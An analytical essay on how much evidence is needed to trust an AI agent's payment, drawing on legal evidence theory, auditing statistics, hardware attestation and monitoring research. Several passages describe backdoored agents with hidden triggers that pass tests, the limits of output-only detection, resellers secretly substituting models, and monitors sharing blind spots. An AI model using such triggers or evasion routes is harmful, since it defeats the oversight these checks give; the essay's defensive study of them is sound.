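Courts face a similar question when the only evidence against someone is a frequency. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, Schauer (2021) quotes the best-known example, from a 1977 book by L. Jonathan Cohen. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organizers sue one spectator for the admission money. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claim needs only to be more probable than not. By that reasoning, the organizers should win against him and each of the other 999 spectators.

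Most people think that would be unjust, and the philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in experiments. Yet courts accept individual evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will generally rely on the witness but not on the market share.

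One could reply that the witness's evidence also rests on a frequency. Of 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses in similar conditions, about 30 will belong to someone else. Enoch and colleagues accept this point, which they credit to Jonathan Koehler and Daniel Shaviro. Schauer is also among the few who have defended the statistical verdict. If the point about the witness is right, the difference between the two cases can't be that only one involves statistics.

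Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the difference is causal. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and six of every ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. If a witness reports a red taxi, the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to the witness. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with the accident. Some statistics do have a causal connection to the case, though. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the disparity and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

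Evidence can also be individualized for one claim but not for another. The driver saw a taxi enter her path but couldn't see its color, so her testimony is individualized evidence that a taxi caused the crash, but not that a *red* taxi did. Similarly, a signature on a payment instruction is causally connected to the key that made it, but not to whether the company owed the money.

Thomson thinks individualized evidence matters because it offers a kind of guarantee, so that a correct verdict isn't just luck. How sure someone must be of having a guarantee depends on what another person could lose by relying on it. Remembering that there is cold chicken in the icebox is enough if a mistake would at worst mean a wasted trip to the kitchen, but if a mistake would be terrible, the person who remembers it should get up and look.

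Enoch and colleagues propose a test called *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it if it had been false. Suppose someone believes that a lottery ticket lost because its chance of winning was one in a million. If the ticket had won, the odds would have been the same, so the person would still have believed it lost. If the person had instead checked the results in a newspaper, a winning ticket would probably have changed the belief, even if the overall chance of error is also one in a million. The verdict based on the witness passes this test, and the one based on market share fails it.

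Sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge has known counterexamples. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related condition called safety, which a belief meets, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against his objections in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

Enoch and colleagues also don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask which legal system a parent would want for their children, and choose one that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only on sensitive evidence. They argue for treating statistical evidence with suspicion because of its effect on incentives. If a court would hold a spectator liable whether or not he paid, the prospect of a lawsuit gives him no reason to pay.

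Schauer raises a different objection to the rodeo case. A court starts with a particular act, such as one fraudulent entry at a certain place and time, and asks whether the defendant committed it, not whether he committed some unspecified wrong. With no other evidence, the probability that a given spectator made that particular entry is 1 in 1,000, not 501 in 1,000. This objection doesn't affect the bus case, because the harmful act there is already specific.

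If a random audit shows that about 1% of payments were wrong, the company could use that result to seek a lower fee from the agent's vendor without identifying any of the wrong payments. But to ask a bank to return money, it has to say which payment was wrong.

### Would the evidence have looked different?

The sensitivity question applies directly to the evidence for the $48,000 payment. Had the payment been wrong, would this evidence have looked different?

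| Evidence | Would it have looked different? |
|---|---|
| A valid signature on the instruction | Only if someone without the key had altered or forged the instruction |
| A proof that the payment matches the order and the supplier record | Yes, for a wrong amount or a miscopied account number, but not for a false record |
| A monitor that passed the payment | Often, if the error resembles those the monitor usually catches |
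| A score of 3,000 clean tests | No |
| A shortlist with only one account | Only if the error would have made the agent unsure |
| A call to the supplier's old phone number | Very probably, because the real supplier would have denied the change |

The answers depend on how the payment might have gone wrong. For this payment, the main danger is a false supplier record, so the phone call is the most useful evidence in the table.

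A test score can instead be sensitive to the agent's quality. A much worse agent would probably not have passed 3,000 tests. So the score meets the first section's standard that trust is warranted only if it would fall when the system got worse.

Sensitive evidence isn't always strong, though. Passing a monitor is sensitive evidence that a payment is correct. But as the monitor example showed, a payment that follows a change of bank details can pass and still be far more likely to be wrong than an average unchecked payment, which is supported only by the frequency of correct payments.

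A phone call could do far more. If calls expose 99% of false changes and almost never cast doubt on a real one, a call that confirms the new account would lower the chance of error from the 20% in the earlier table to about 1 in 400. But the 99% is itself a frequency from past calls, and it would be too high in a case where a fraudster had also changed the phone number on file.

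## Does a test result apply to the system that answered?

A test score describes the system that took the test, but the vendor's payment instruction doesn't show which system wrote it. The vendor may now run a cheaper model than the one it tested, or it may have edited the agent's instructions last night. In either case, 3,000 clean tests could be very weak evidence about the $48,000 payment.

### Paying for one model and getting another

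Some services resell access to well-known models through their own accounts, without documenting where they send each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. In late 2025 they audited three of them closely, comparing eight models on each service (24 endpoints in total) with the official versions.

The largest gap was for Gemini-2.5-flash on a set of medical exam questions. It scored 83.82% through Google's service and about 37% through the three resellers. Anyone who relied on the official score when buying from a reseller would have overestimated the model's score by almost 47 points.

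The researchers also used a fingerprint test, which sends chosen questions to a model and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes.

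Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but not proof, and that it does not show what the seller intended. In their own results, Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services even though its accuracy had fallen sharply. They suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. GPT-5 at two services matched a model with 9 billion parameters, yet it lost only 2 to 8 points on a hard math exam. They suggest that a substitute can keep up with the original on standard tests, but that seems unlikely for such a small model on such hard questions. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have switched models between tests.

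The findings cover three services over a few months, and a service that passes today can change its model tomorrow.

### Finding a substitute in a batch

A dishonest provider could send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe such partial substitution as "invisible in any single response" and look for it across a batch of responses. Their audit needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so it works only for open models.

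1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and scores each response by how much more surprising its text is, under the advertised model, than that model's typical output. The score is in standard deviations.
2. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, until the scores average about zero. Honest providers use different settings, but these mostly shift the whole batch together, so this step removes most of their effect.
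3. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider would usually produce.

For long responses from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 5 in 200. Honest services also produce some very surprising responses, so a single one is weak evidence of substitution.

When 10% of responses came from a substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It falsely flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the responses.

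A positive result applies to the service as a whole. Suppose the company learns that its vendor sends 10% of invoices, chosen at random, to a substitute. The chance that the substitute handled the $48,000 invoice is 10%, the same as for any other invoice. If the vendor chooses the invoices in some other way, the company doesn't know the chance for that invoice.

Larger batches have limits too. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, consider someone who tampers with a deployed agent. Let ε be the average difference between the original and altered agents' output distributions on the test prompts. For any method that looks only at the outputs of N tests,

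detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ N × ε

If ε is 0.001, 100 tests give an advantage of at most 10 percentage points. If ε is zero, no number of tests helps.

They built an altered agent with a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. On the ordinary test tasks, its decisions matched the original agent's every time, but when the trigger was present, 81% of its outputs were harmful. In an invoice agent, the trigger could be one supplier's name. Comparing the hash of the agent's instructions with the hash of the approved version would reveal the change without any tests.

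### Joining the test to the response

The hardware that attests to a response can also attest to a test. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, have a TEE sign two statements:

test: Sign( hash(model), hash(test data), score )

response: Sign( hash(model), hash(input), hash(output) )

If the model's hash is the same in both statements, the score belongs to the model that gave the response. Duddu and colleagues note that the second statement is useful only to someone who knows how good the model is. They put the signed statements into "property cards", short documents that list a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, or the origin of a single output. A provider could still get an attested high score by using an easy test, so Duddu and colleagues also want a trusted organization to certify the test data.

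They used small models, with at most 15 million parameters. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a similar chain in *Attestable Audits* for a language model whose owner and auditor don't trust each other.

1. The owner sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and code. Neither party sees the other's files.
2. The TEE runs the test, signs the result together with hashes of the model, questions and code, and publishes the signed statement in a public log.
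3. When the model goes into service, another TEE compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.
4. Each response then comes with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the test result.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with $0.12 on a GPU. Newer GPUs have secure modes. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used one and found that measuring and attesting added less than 11% to the time for common operations, not counting the overhead of the secure hardware itself. Cost is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2025, though the company still has to trust the hardware's makers.

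Schnabl and colleagues allow a model's owner to test a compressed version and deploy the full version, with a signed statement proving that the compressed version came from the full one. The statement doesn't prove that the two perform equally well. On a set of exam questions, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the full version 58.9%, partly because they ran with different context lengths. The company should ask for a test of the version that will handle its invoices.

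### Checking a score with fewer tests

An auditor without secure hardware can check a vendor's reported score by repeating part of the test. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that the auditor can verify a failure rate to within a margin g by grading roughly 1/g cases, while the vendor grades roughly 1/g². With a margin of 1 percentage point, that is on the order of 100 cases for the auditor and 10,000 for the vendor.

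In the simplest version, the vendor must send the auditor its verdict on each of 10,000 test invoices before it learns which ones the auditor will check. The auditor then regrades a random sample. To make the failure rate look 1 percentage point lower than it is, the vendor has to falsify at least 100 verdicts. By regrading 300 invoices, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false verdict.

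The vendor could also train its agent on the test invoices if it knew them in advance. Couteau and colleagues suggest generating them from a public random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after the vendor has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can then check the same set of verdicts. With real invoices, the auditor would have to collect all 10,000, even though it would grade only a few hundred.

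Generated invoices may differ from real ones, and this matters most for rare cases. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that generated and real data give to any event. The overall failure rate can then differ by at most τ. But in a group that makes up a share β of the generated data, it can differ by as much as

2τ / (β − τ)

β is 0.4% for payments that follow a change of bank details. If τ is only 0.1%, the bound is 67 percentage points, so a good score on generated invoices would guarantee very little about payments like the $48,000 one.

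A company choosing between two vendors can sometimes check even less. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies two competing parties, at least one of which is honest. Each vendor reports both agents' answers and the correct answer for every test case. If the reports disagree, the company checks one disputed value itself and then relies on the report from the vendor that got it right.

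These methods establish the score of the model that the vendor provided for the audit. Couteau and colleagues assume that the vendor doesn't change the model during the audit. The company would still need an attested hash to know that the same model handled its invoice.

### What the hash has to cover

A hash of the weights alone would miss a change like the one suspected at the resellers, where the real model may have run with less reasoning. The software around a model also affects what an agent does. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this software the harness and treats it as part of what an agent test measures. *AgentEval* (2026), a system for testing agents, fixes the configuration before each run and counts different harnesses as different configurations.

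Su and colleagues use a manifest, which lists a separate hash for each part of the agent. For the invoice agent, it could look like this:

| Part | What to hash | A change that could cause a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens | A cheaper model misreads account numbers |
| Instructions | The standing prompt and the template that formats each message | A new line exempts one supplier from the order check |
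| Tools | Their code, their descriptions and the services they contact | The lookup tool reads an old copy of the supplier record |
| Guardrails | The filter's code, model and thresholds | A higher threshold lets suspicious payments through |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning limit and software versions | With less reasoning, the agent skips the search for duplicates |
| Output code | The program that converts answers to the bank's format | The program drops a digit |

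If the manifest omits part of a system, the hashes can still match after the system's behavior has changed substantially. Su and colleagues raised a test agent's temperature from 0 to 0.7, which changed a third of its outputs. Adding an instruction to the message template changed 78% of them. The manifest listed neither the temperature nor the template, so the hashes still matched.

Invoices and supplier records change every day, so they belong in the input hash that accompanies each response. Chantasantitam and colleagues do something similar for conversations by attesting to the earlier messages along with each new answer.

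Outside services are harder to cover. If the vendor's agent calls GPT-5 through a reseller, the manifest can contain the model's name and the reseller's address, but both stay the same when the reseller switches to another model. The company would need a separate attestation from the service that runs the model.

### After an update

Even a harmless change to a listed part breaks the match with the test. When Su and colleagues reworded an agent's instructions without changing any of its decisions, the hash comparison failed just as it would have for an attack. The vendor then has to repeat the test or persuade the company that the change doesn't matter. The manifest helps the vendor make that case by showing which part changed, but the claim then depends on judgment as well as on the test.

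Repeating the test is often practical if a program can grade the results, since many copies of the agent can run at once. But frequent retesting gives the vendor more chances to pass by luck. If the vendor tries 14 versions that each fail on 0.1% of payments, there is about an even chance that at least one will complete 3,000 tests without a failure. The company should therefore ask to see the failed runs too. A public log like the one in Schnabl and colleagues' design could show them, provided the vendor can't keep results out of it.

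### Still an average

Suppose every link holds, and the $48,000 instruction comes with an attestation that the agent that wrote it has the same hash as the agent that passed all 3,000 tests. The company can then apply the 0.1% bound on the failure rate to this agent, assuming that its real invoices resemble the test invoices. But the company can't tell from the matching hash whether this invoice is one of the failures.

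A matching hash also does not show that the agent is free of hidden behavior. If the vendor had put a trigger in the agent before the test, the tested agent and the deployed one would both contain it. The hashes would match, and the tests would not reveal the hidden behavior unless they happened to include the trigger.

The chain would be more useful for this payment if the attested results included the 299 clean tests on changed bank details described earlier. The company could then use the 1% bound from those tests, which is ten times looser than the overall bound but applies to payments much more like the $48,000 one.

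## How can the two kinds of evidence be combined while an agent runs?

Once the agent handles the company's money, the company can check each payment before releasing it and audit a random sample of payments afterwards. The checks stop particular errors, and the audit measures how many still get through.

### One procedure for the invoice agent

1. A program compares every payment with the order, the approved payees and the complete payment history, and stops it if a comparison fails. If the supplier's bank details changed recently, the program also holds the payment until an employee confirms the new account by calling the supplier's old number.
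2. A calibrated monitor scores every payment that gets through the first step.
3. An employee reviews the payments that the monitor flags and releases or rejects each one.
4. Auditors draw a random sample of released payments. For each, they establish whether the company owed the money and whether the right party received it.

Suppose, as in the monitor example, that 10 of the month's 10,000 payments are wrong, 8 of them among the 40 that follow a change of bank details, and that the monitor flags 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. Suppose also that the phone calls expose 99% of false changes, and that all 10 wrong payments match the company's records.

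| Step | What it adds | Wrong payments left |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with records | Stops wrong amounts, unapproved payees and duplicates, but none of these ten | 10 |
| Phone calls about 40 payments | Stop nearly all of the 8 false changes | 2.1 |
| Monitor | Flags about 202 payments, 2 of them wrong, and passes about 9,790 | 0.2 among those it passes |
| Employee's review of the flags | Stops the flagged errors that the employee recognizes | 0.2 to 2.1 in total |
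| Random audit | Stops nothing, but measures what got through | Unchanged |

At best, one wrong payment gets through about every five months, but if the employee approves everything, about two get through every month. The $48,000 payment waits for a phone call regardless of its monitor score.

These figures depend on the assumed error rates, which may be too optimistic, as they were for Dubey's judge. The audit is the only step that doesn't rely on such assumptions.

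### Auditing what went out

Suppose the auditors check 300 of the 9,790 payments that the monitor passed and find no errors. By the zero-failure bound used for tests, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 9,790 are wrong, which could still be 97 payments a month.

With 3,000 clean audits, the bound falls to 0.1%, or about 10 payments a month. At 300 audits a month this takes ten months, and the bound holds only if the agent, the monitor and the mix of payments stay the same throughout. Confirming the 0.2 in the table would take about 141,000 clean audits, more than the number of payments the company makes in a year. The audit can therefore rule out a serious failure, but it can't confirm that the procedure works as well as the table suggests.

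The roughly 200 payments the employee releases need a separate sample, because errors among them depend on the employee as well as the agent.

### Auditing suspicious payments more often

Most randomly chosen payments are fine, so auditors may prefer to check only suspicious ones. They would find more errors per hour but could no longer estimate the overall error rate. If they check the 290 payments with the worst monitor scores and find nothing wrong, they still don't know how many of the other 9,500 contain errors, and those would include any fraud the monitor can't detect.

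Auditors can correct the estimate by giving every payment a known chance of being audited and weighting each error they find by the inverse of that chance. For example, they could audit all 290 suspicious payments and a random 1 in 50 of the others, for 480 audits in total. Each error found among the suspicious payments would then count once, and each error found among the others would count 50 times, because the audits catch only about 1 in 50 of those.

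If 480 audits find six errors, the unweighted estimate is that 1.25% of payments are wrong, or 122 a month. The weighted estimate is 6 if all six errors were among the suspicious payments, and 55 if one was among the others. The weighted estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one month. Even if the 190 audits of the other payments find no errors, those 9,500 payments could still contain up to 149 errors at 95% confidence.

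A model's predictions can make the estimate steadier. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), each unaudited case contributes its predicted value, and each audited case contributes

prediction + (truth − prediction) / audit probability

If the model gives a correct payment a 2% chance of being wrong, and the payment has a 1 in 50 chance of being audited, it contributes 0.02 to the estimate if nobody audits it and 0.02 − 50 × 0.02 = −0.98 if somebody does. Its expected contribution is zero, which is right for a correct payment. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model predicts badly, provided the auditors fix the audit probabilities in advance and every case has some chance of an audit. The paper recommends random human audits as the default wherever there is a budget for them.

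*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate what share of a company's money its records misstate. Auditors sample transactions in proportion to their value, so they are 480 times as likely to pick a $48,000 payment first as any given $100 payment. They can also multiply each value by an AI system's suspicion score, which reduces the number of transactions they need to check if the scores predict misstatements well. For scores of unknown quality, the paper provides a version of the method that learns to ignore them if they turn out to be useless.

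Weighted audits can also decide which outputs to release. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. The threshold rises sharply when the expert finds an error in one of these random spot checks, and falls slightly when the error is in a below-threshold decision. With a 2% spot-check rate and a target of letting 10% of errors through, the rise is 440 times the fall.

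This keeps the share of errors that escape near the target even if an adversary chooses when errors occur. But the allowed deviation from the target includes the term

1 / (spot-check rate × number of errors)

With 2% spot checks and ten errors a month, this term alone would take more than four years to fall to 10 percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantees can be weak when errors are rare, and they propose a different error measure for those cases.

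### When can the auditors stop?

The zero-failure bound assumes that the auditors choose the number of audits in advance. But they may look at the results every week and stop once the results are good enough. Suppose they wait for 299 clean audits in a row and start counting again after each error. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong will produce such a run after about 1,900 audits on average. The auditors would then wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below 1%.

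An anytime-valid test lets them stop whenever they like. To reject a failure rate of 1% in favor of 0.1%, they start with evidence of 1 and multiply it after each audit:

clean audit: × 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.009

error: × 0.001/0.01 = 0.1

Each factor is the probability of the result at a 0.1% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

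The test is then like a series of fair bets, so the evidence isn't expected to grow. An inequality Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditors continue. If the true rate is above 1%, the evidence tends to shrink and the same limit applies. The auditors can therefore reject a rate of 1% or more, at 95% confidence, as soon as the evidence reaches 20.

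That takes 332 clean audits, compared with 299 when the number of audits is fixed in advance. One error divides the evidence by 10, and recovering from that takes about 255 more clean audits.

An agent with a rate of 0.5% also has about an even chance of reaching 20 at some point, so reaching 20 doesn't establish that the rate is 0.1%. If that agent doesn't reach 20 early, it probably never will, because on average its errors reduce the evidence faster than its clean audits add to it. Factors designed for a 0.5% rate would suit it better, but then even a perfect agent would need 595 audits to reach 20.

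*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines such bets with weighted audits. AI judges score every case, and people audit some cases at random, with probabilities that depend on past results. Auditors can also search for groups of cases where the system does badly, as in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). But finding no such group among generated cases doesn't rule out one among real cases.

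### Why election audits need paper

A risk-limiting audit checks an election result by sampling ballots. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) defines it as an audit with a known minimum chance of correcting the reported outcome if that outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 5%, the chance is at least 95%. If the sample doesn't provide enough evidence for the reported winner, officials can count every ballot by hand, and the result replaces the reported one. *RiLACS* (2021) shows how officials can draw ballots one at a time and either stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough or continue for extra assurance, while keeping the same risk limit.

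Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that it covers a Senate race decided by 12 percentage points, and that 16 states already use the process. The kind of test described above would need about 415 ballots on average in a two-candidate race split 56% to 44%, and about 60,000 in one with a 1-point margin. These numbers barely depend on how many millions of people voted.

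The audit also needs a trustworthy paper record of every vote. Appel and Stark call an audit of an untrustworthy record "security theater". They don't accept ballots printed by touchscreen machines, because voters rarely check the printout; in one experiment, the machine changed a vote on every ballot and only 7% of voters noticed. Appel and Stark also call for a separate compliance audit to establish that the record contains every valid vote exactly once and that nobody has tampered with it.

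For the payment audit, auditors need evidence that neither the agent nor a fraudster could have written, such as the supplier's confirmation that the money arrived. If they relied on the supplier record, they would approve every payment to a fraudster's account listed there. They should also draw their sample from the bank statement, because the agent's log could omit payments.

### Stopping an agent partway through a task

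Betting can also provide evidence about a single task. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use it to test after every step whether an agent is going to fail. A separate model scores each step, and E-valuator computes

evidence of failure = probability of these scores in failed tasks / probability of these scores in successful tasks

A classifier trained on past tasks estimates how much the evidence from an agent's steps so far changes the odds that its task will fail. Suppose 90% of tasks succeed, but after three steps the classifier gives this one a 30% chance of success. The evidence from those steps has multiplied the odds of failure by 21, from 1:9 to 7:3.

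If the ratio were exact, stopping every task that reached 20 would stop at most 5% of those that would have succeeded. Because the ratio is only an estimate, E-valuator sets its threshold from the highest values that past successful tasks reached. To limit false alarms to 2% with the paper's settings, the company would need at least 343 correct past payments for this step, which it could easily collect.

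On a set of questions that require several lookups, with a false alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of good ones. Applying the same cutoff to the raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of good ones. On math problems, stopping runs early kept 86% of the agent's accuracy and used 84% of the tokens. Losing 14% of the accuracy to save 16% of the tokens is a poor trade, although the other score-based methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

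Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with their own single threshold. The "anytime" version exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral's math solutions when the limit was 5% and when it was 10%. The other version, which sets its threshold from past successes, stayed within the limit.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses human-readable rules instead of a scoring model. Its program starts with 5,356 possible conditions, such as a recent tool error or a repeated action, and searches for a combination that separates failed runs from successful ones. For a coding agent, this search produced seven rules. The evidence of failure grows by about 6.5% at each step where at least one rule applies and shrinks by about 23% at every other step. The program stops the agent if the evidence reaches 100.

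In a test on 120 runs of an agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, the method stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. Of the runs it let continue, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs.

A threshold of 100 limits the program to stopping 1% of good runs, provided that the rules apply no more often in good runs than a reference level learned in training. But the search for that level allowed 10% of the good training runs to exceed it. The program stopped 13.6% of the 22 successful runs observed, and with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The guarantee also requires new runs to be exchangeable with past runs of the same kind, successful or failed.

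The method is for long tasks. The invoice agent takes about five steps per payment, but the evidence would take 73 steps to reach 100 even if a rule applied at every step.

### Noticing a change after deployment

A reliable agent can become worse. If the auditors kept multiplying the evidence from the earlier test, years of good results could outweigh a recent series of errors, making the decline harder to notice.

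Change detection gives past success less influence. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, the auditors reverse the factors, so that each error multiplies the evidence by 10 and each clean audit multiplies it by about 0.991. Whenever the evidence falls below 1, they reset it to 1. If they raise an alarm at 3,600, false alarms will be at least 3,600 audits apart on average, or a year at 300 audits a month. If the failure rate jumps to 1%, the alarm will take roughly two months, during which the agent will make about 190 wrong payments. More audits or a lower threshold would shorten the delay, but a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

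*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists many things that can change after deployment, including the users, the documents a system retrieves, its tools and the model itself. After an alarm, earlier calibration guarantees may no longer apply. The company might then have to send more payments to employees while it collects newly labelled payments to recalibrate the monitor.

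Per-interaction evidence can reveal some changes to the agent much faster than audits can. If the vendor attests to a hash of the agent's parts with every response, the company can detect an update to those parts on the first payment after it. The company can then restart the audit evidence at 1, because the old audits were of a different agent. It still needs the audit, because the hash won't reveal a new type of fraud.

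Auditors can also miss a change if they don't check the cases it affects. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers developers who release some updates on test results alone and try others in live experiments first. In its simulations, a detector that used only the live experiments detected one kind of change in 1.7% of runs. The paper proposes auditing some of the updates released on test results alone and returning to the old process if the audited updates do worse than predicted. Similarly, an audit of only the payments that employees reviewed could miss a change in those that nobody reviewed.

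### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Two checks that each miss 10% of wrong payments will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. If both miss the same payments, the second check catches none of the ones the first missed, and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several checks on 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. One was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were AI judges.

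| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

By Yang's measure, the two judges were worth about 1.3 independent checks. This overlap may arise because judges share blind spots or because some actions are hard for any judge to recognize. Yang couldn't separate the two explanations, and the estimated share of the overlap due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

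Improving one check doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the pattern set's misses by 20%, but the new patterns caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The near-independence of patterns and judges also may not hold. Nobody in the study was trying to evade both, and the patterns missed 52.9% of actions from unfamiliar fields.

The table for the invoice procedure similarly assumes that the monitor's 90% detection rate holds for the two wrong payments that don't follow a change of bank details. But a monitor that catches all eight false changes and only one of the other two would also have a 90% detection rate overall. It would add little to the phone calls, and about one wrong payment a month would get through instead of 0.2.

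Deterministic checks combine more safely. Zhang points out that if no check ever certifies a bad case, the combination won't either, but this holds only while everything the checks rely on is true. A false supplier record can mislead the comparison program, the monitor and the employee if they all use it. The phone call helps because it relies on a different source.

### Three numbers for a release policy

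Zhang proposes reporting three numbers for a system that decides which outputs to release.

- *Coverage* is the share of requests for which the system releases an output.
- The *certified rate* is the share of released outputs that have a valid certificate for a given property. Each property has its own rate.
- The *unsupported-claim rate* is the share of released outputs that are presented as having some property without valid support for it.

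Any one of these numbers could be misleading alone. A system that never answers makes no unsupported claims, but its coverage is zero. If it instead answers everything and marks every answer "uncertified", it has full coverage and still makes no unsupported claims, but its certified rate is zero.

The invoice agent's coverage is about 98% if the company counts only payments that go out without an employee reviewing a flag. Each of these 9,790 payments has a certificate that it matches the order and the supplier record, but only about 32 (0.3%) have a recent phone call confirming that the account belongs to the supplier. If the company labelled all 9,790 "account confirmed by phone", its unsupported-claim rate would be 99.7%, even if nearly every account was right.

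Zhang therefore reports correctness separately, since measuring it requires right answers from another source. For the invoice agent, they come from the random audit.

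## Which evidence should a consequential action require?

The company can't afford to run every check on every payment, so it has to decide which payments need which evidence. A common starting point is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it should prevent.

### The expected-loss rule

A check is worth making if

chance of error × loss × share of errors the check catches > cost of the check

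In the monitor example, 1 in 9,791 of the payments that passed was wrong. If an employee's review costs $10 and always finds the error, the review saves more than it costs only on payments above 9,791 × $10, or about $98,000. The expected loss on the $48,000 payment is $4.90, so under the rule the payment would go through without review.

That answer would be right if the company knew only that the monitor had passed the payment. But the company also knows that the supplier's bank details changed last week, and 8 of the month's 10 wrong payments followed such a change.

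| What the company knows | Chance that the payment is wrong | Expected loss on $48,000 | A $10 review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor passed it | 1 in 9,791 | $4.90 | $98,000 |
| The monitor passed it, and the bank details are old | 1 in 48,800 | $0.98 | $488,000 |
| The monitor passed it, and the bank details changed recently | 1 in 40 | $1,200 | $400 |

The average is wrong for both groups. A company that reviewed every payment above $98,000 would spend $10 reviewing an ordinary $100,000 payment to avoid an expected loss of about $2, and would release the $48,000 payment without review.

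The value of a review also depends on what the reviewer checks. An employee who only rereads the supplier record would catch none of the false changes, so that review would prevent no loss here. A phone call that exposes 99% of them prevents an expected loss of $1,188.

The company can decide to call without knowing the precise error rate. A $10 call about a $48,000 payment is worth making if the chance of error is above about 1 in 4,750. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower, the company would need about 14,000 past payments of this kind without an error, which would take about 30 years at 40 a month. So it couldn't realistically collect enough aggregate evidence to justify skipping the call.

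### What changes the answer

*Reversibility* determines how much of the amount is at stake. An honest supplier who receives $48,000 by mistake will probably return it, while a fraudster will transfer it elsewhere. If the bank held the payment for two days, a phone call on the second day would protect the company just as well as a call before the payment. Making an action reversible can therefore be an alternative to requiring more evidence beforehand.

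An aggregate guarantee may not account for the size of errors. For example, a bound on the share of wrong payments counts a $50 error and a $2 million error equally. A limit on the amount of each payment also caps how large any single error can be.

The effort needed to check work varies greatly between tasks. Reid and colleagues describe software as unusually easy to check, because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and for a long-term plan there may be no right answer to check against. Some of the most consequential actions are also among the hardest to check.

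*The number of similar cases* determines whether the company can estimate an error rate. It can do so from 10,000 invoices a month, but not from a single acquisition. Errors in similar cases can also share a cause. If a fraudster's account stays for a year in the record of a supplier that bills $48,000 a month, the company loses $576,000, so the phone call protects much more than one payment.

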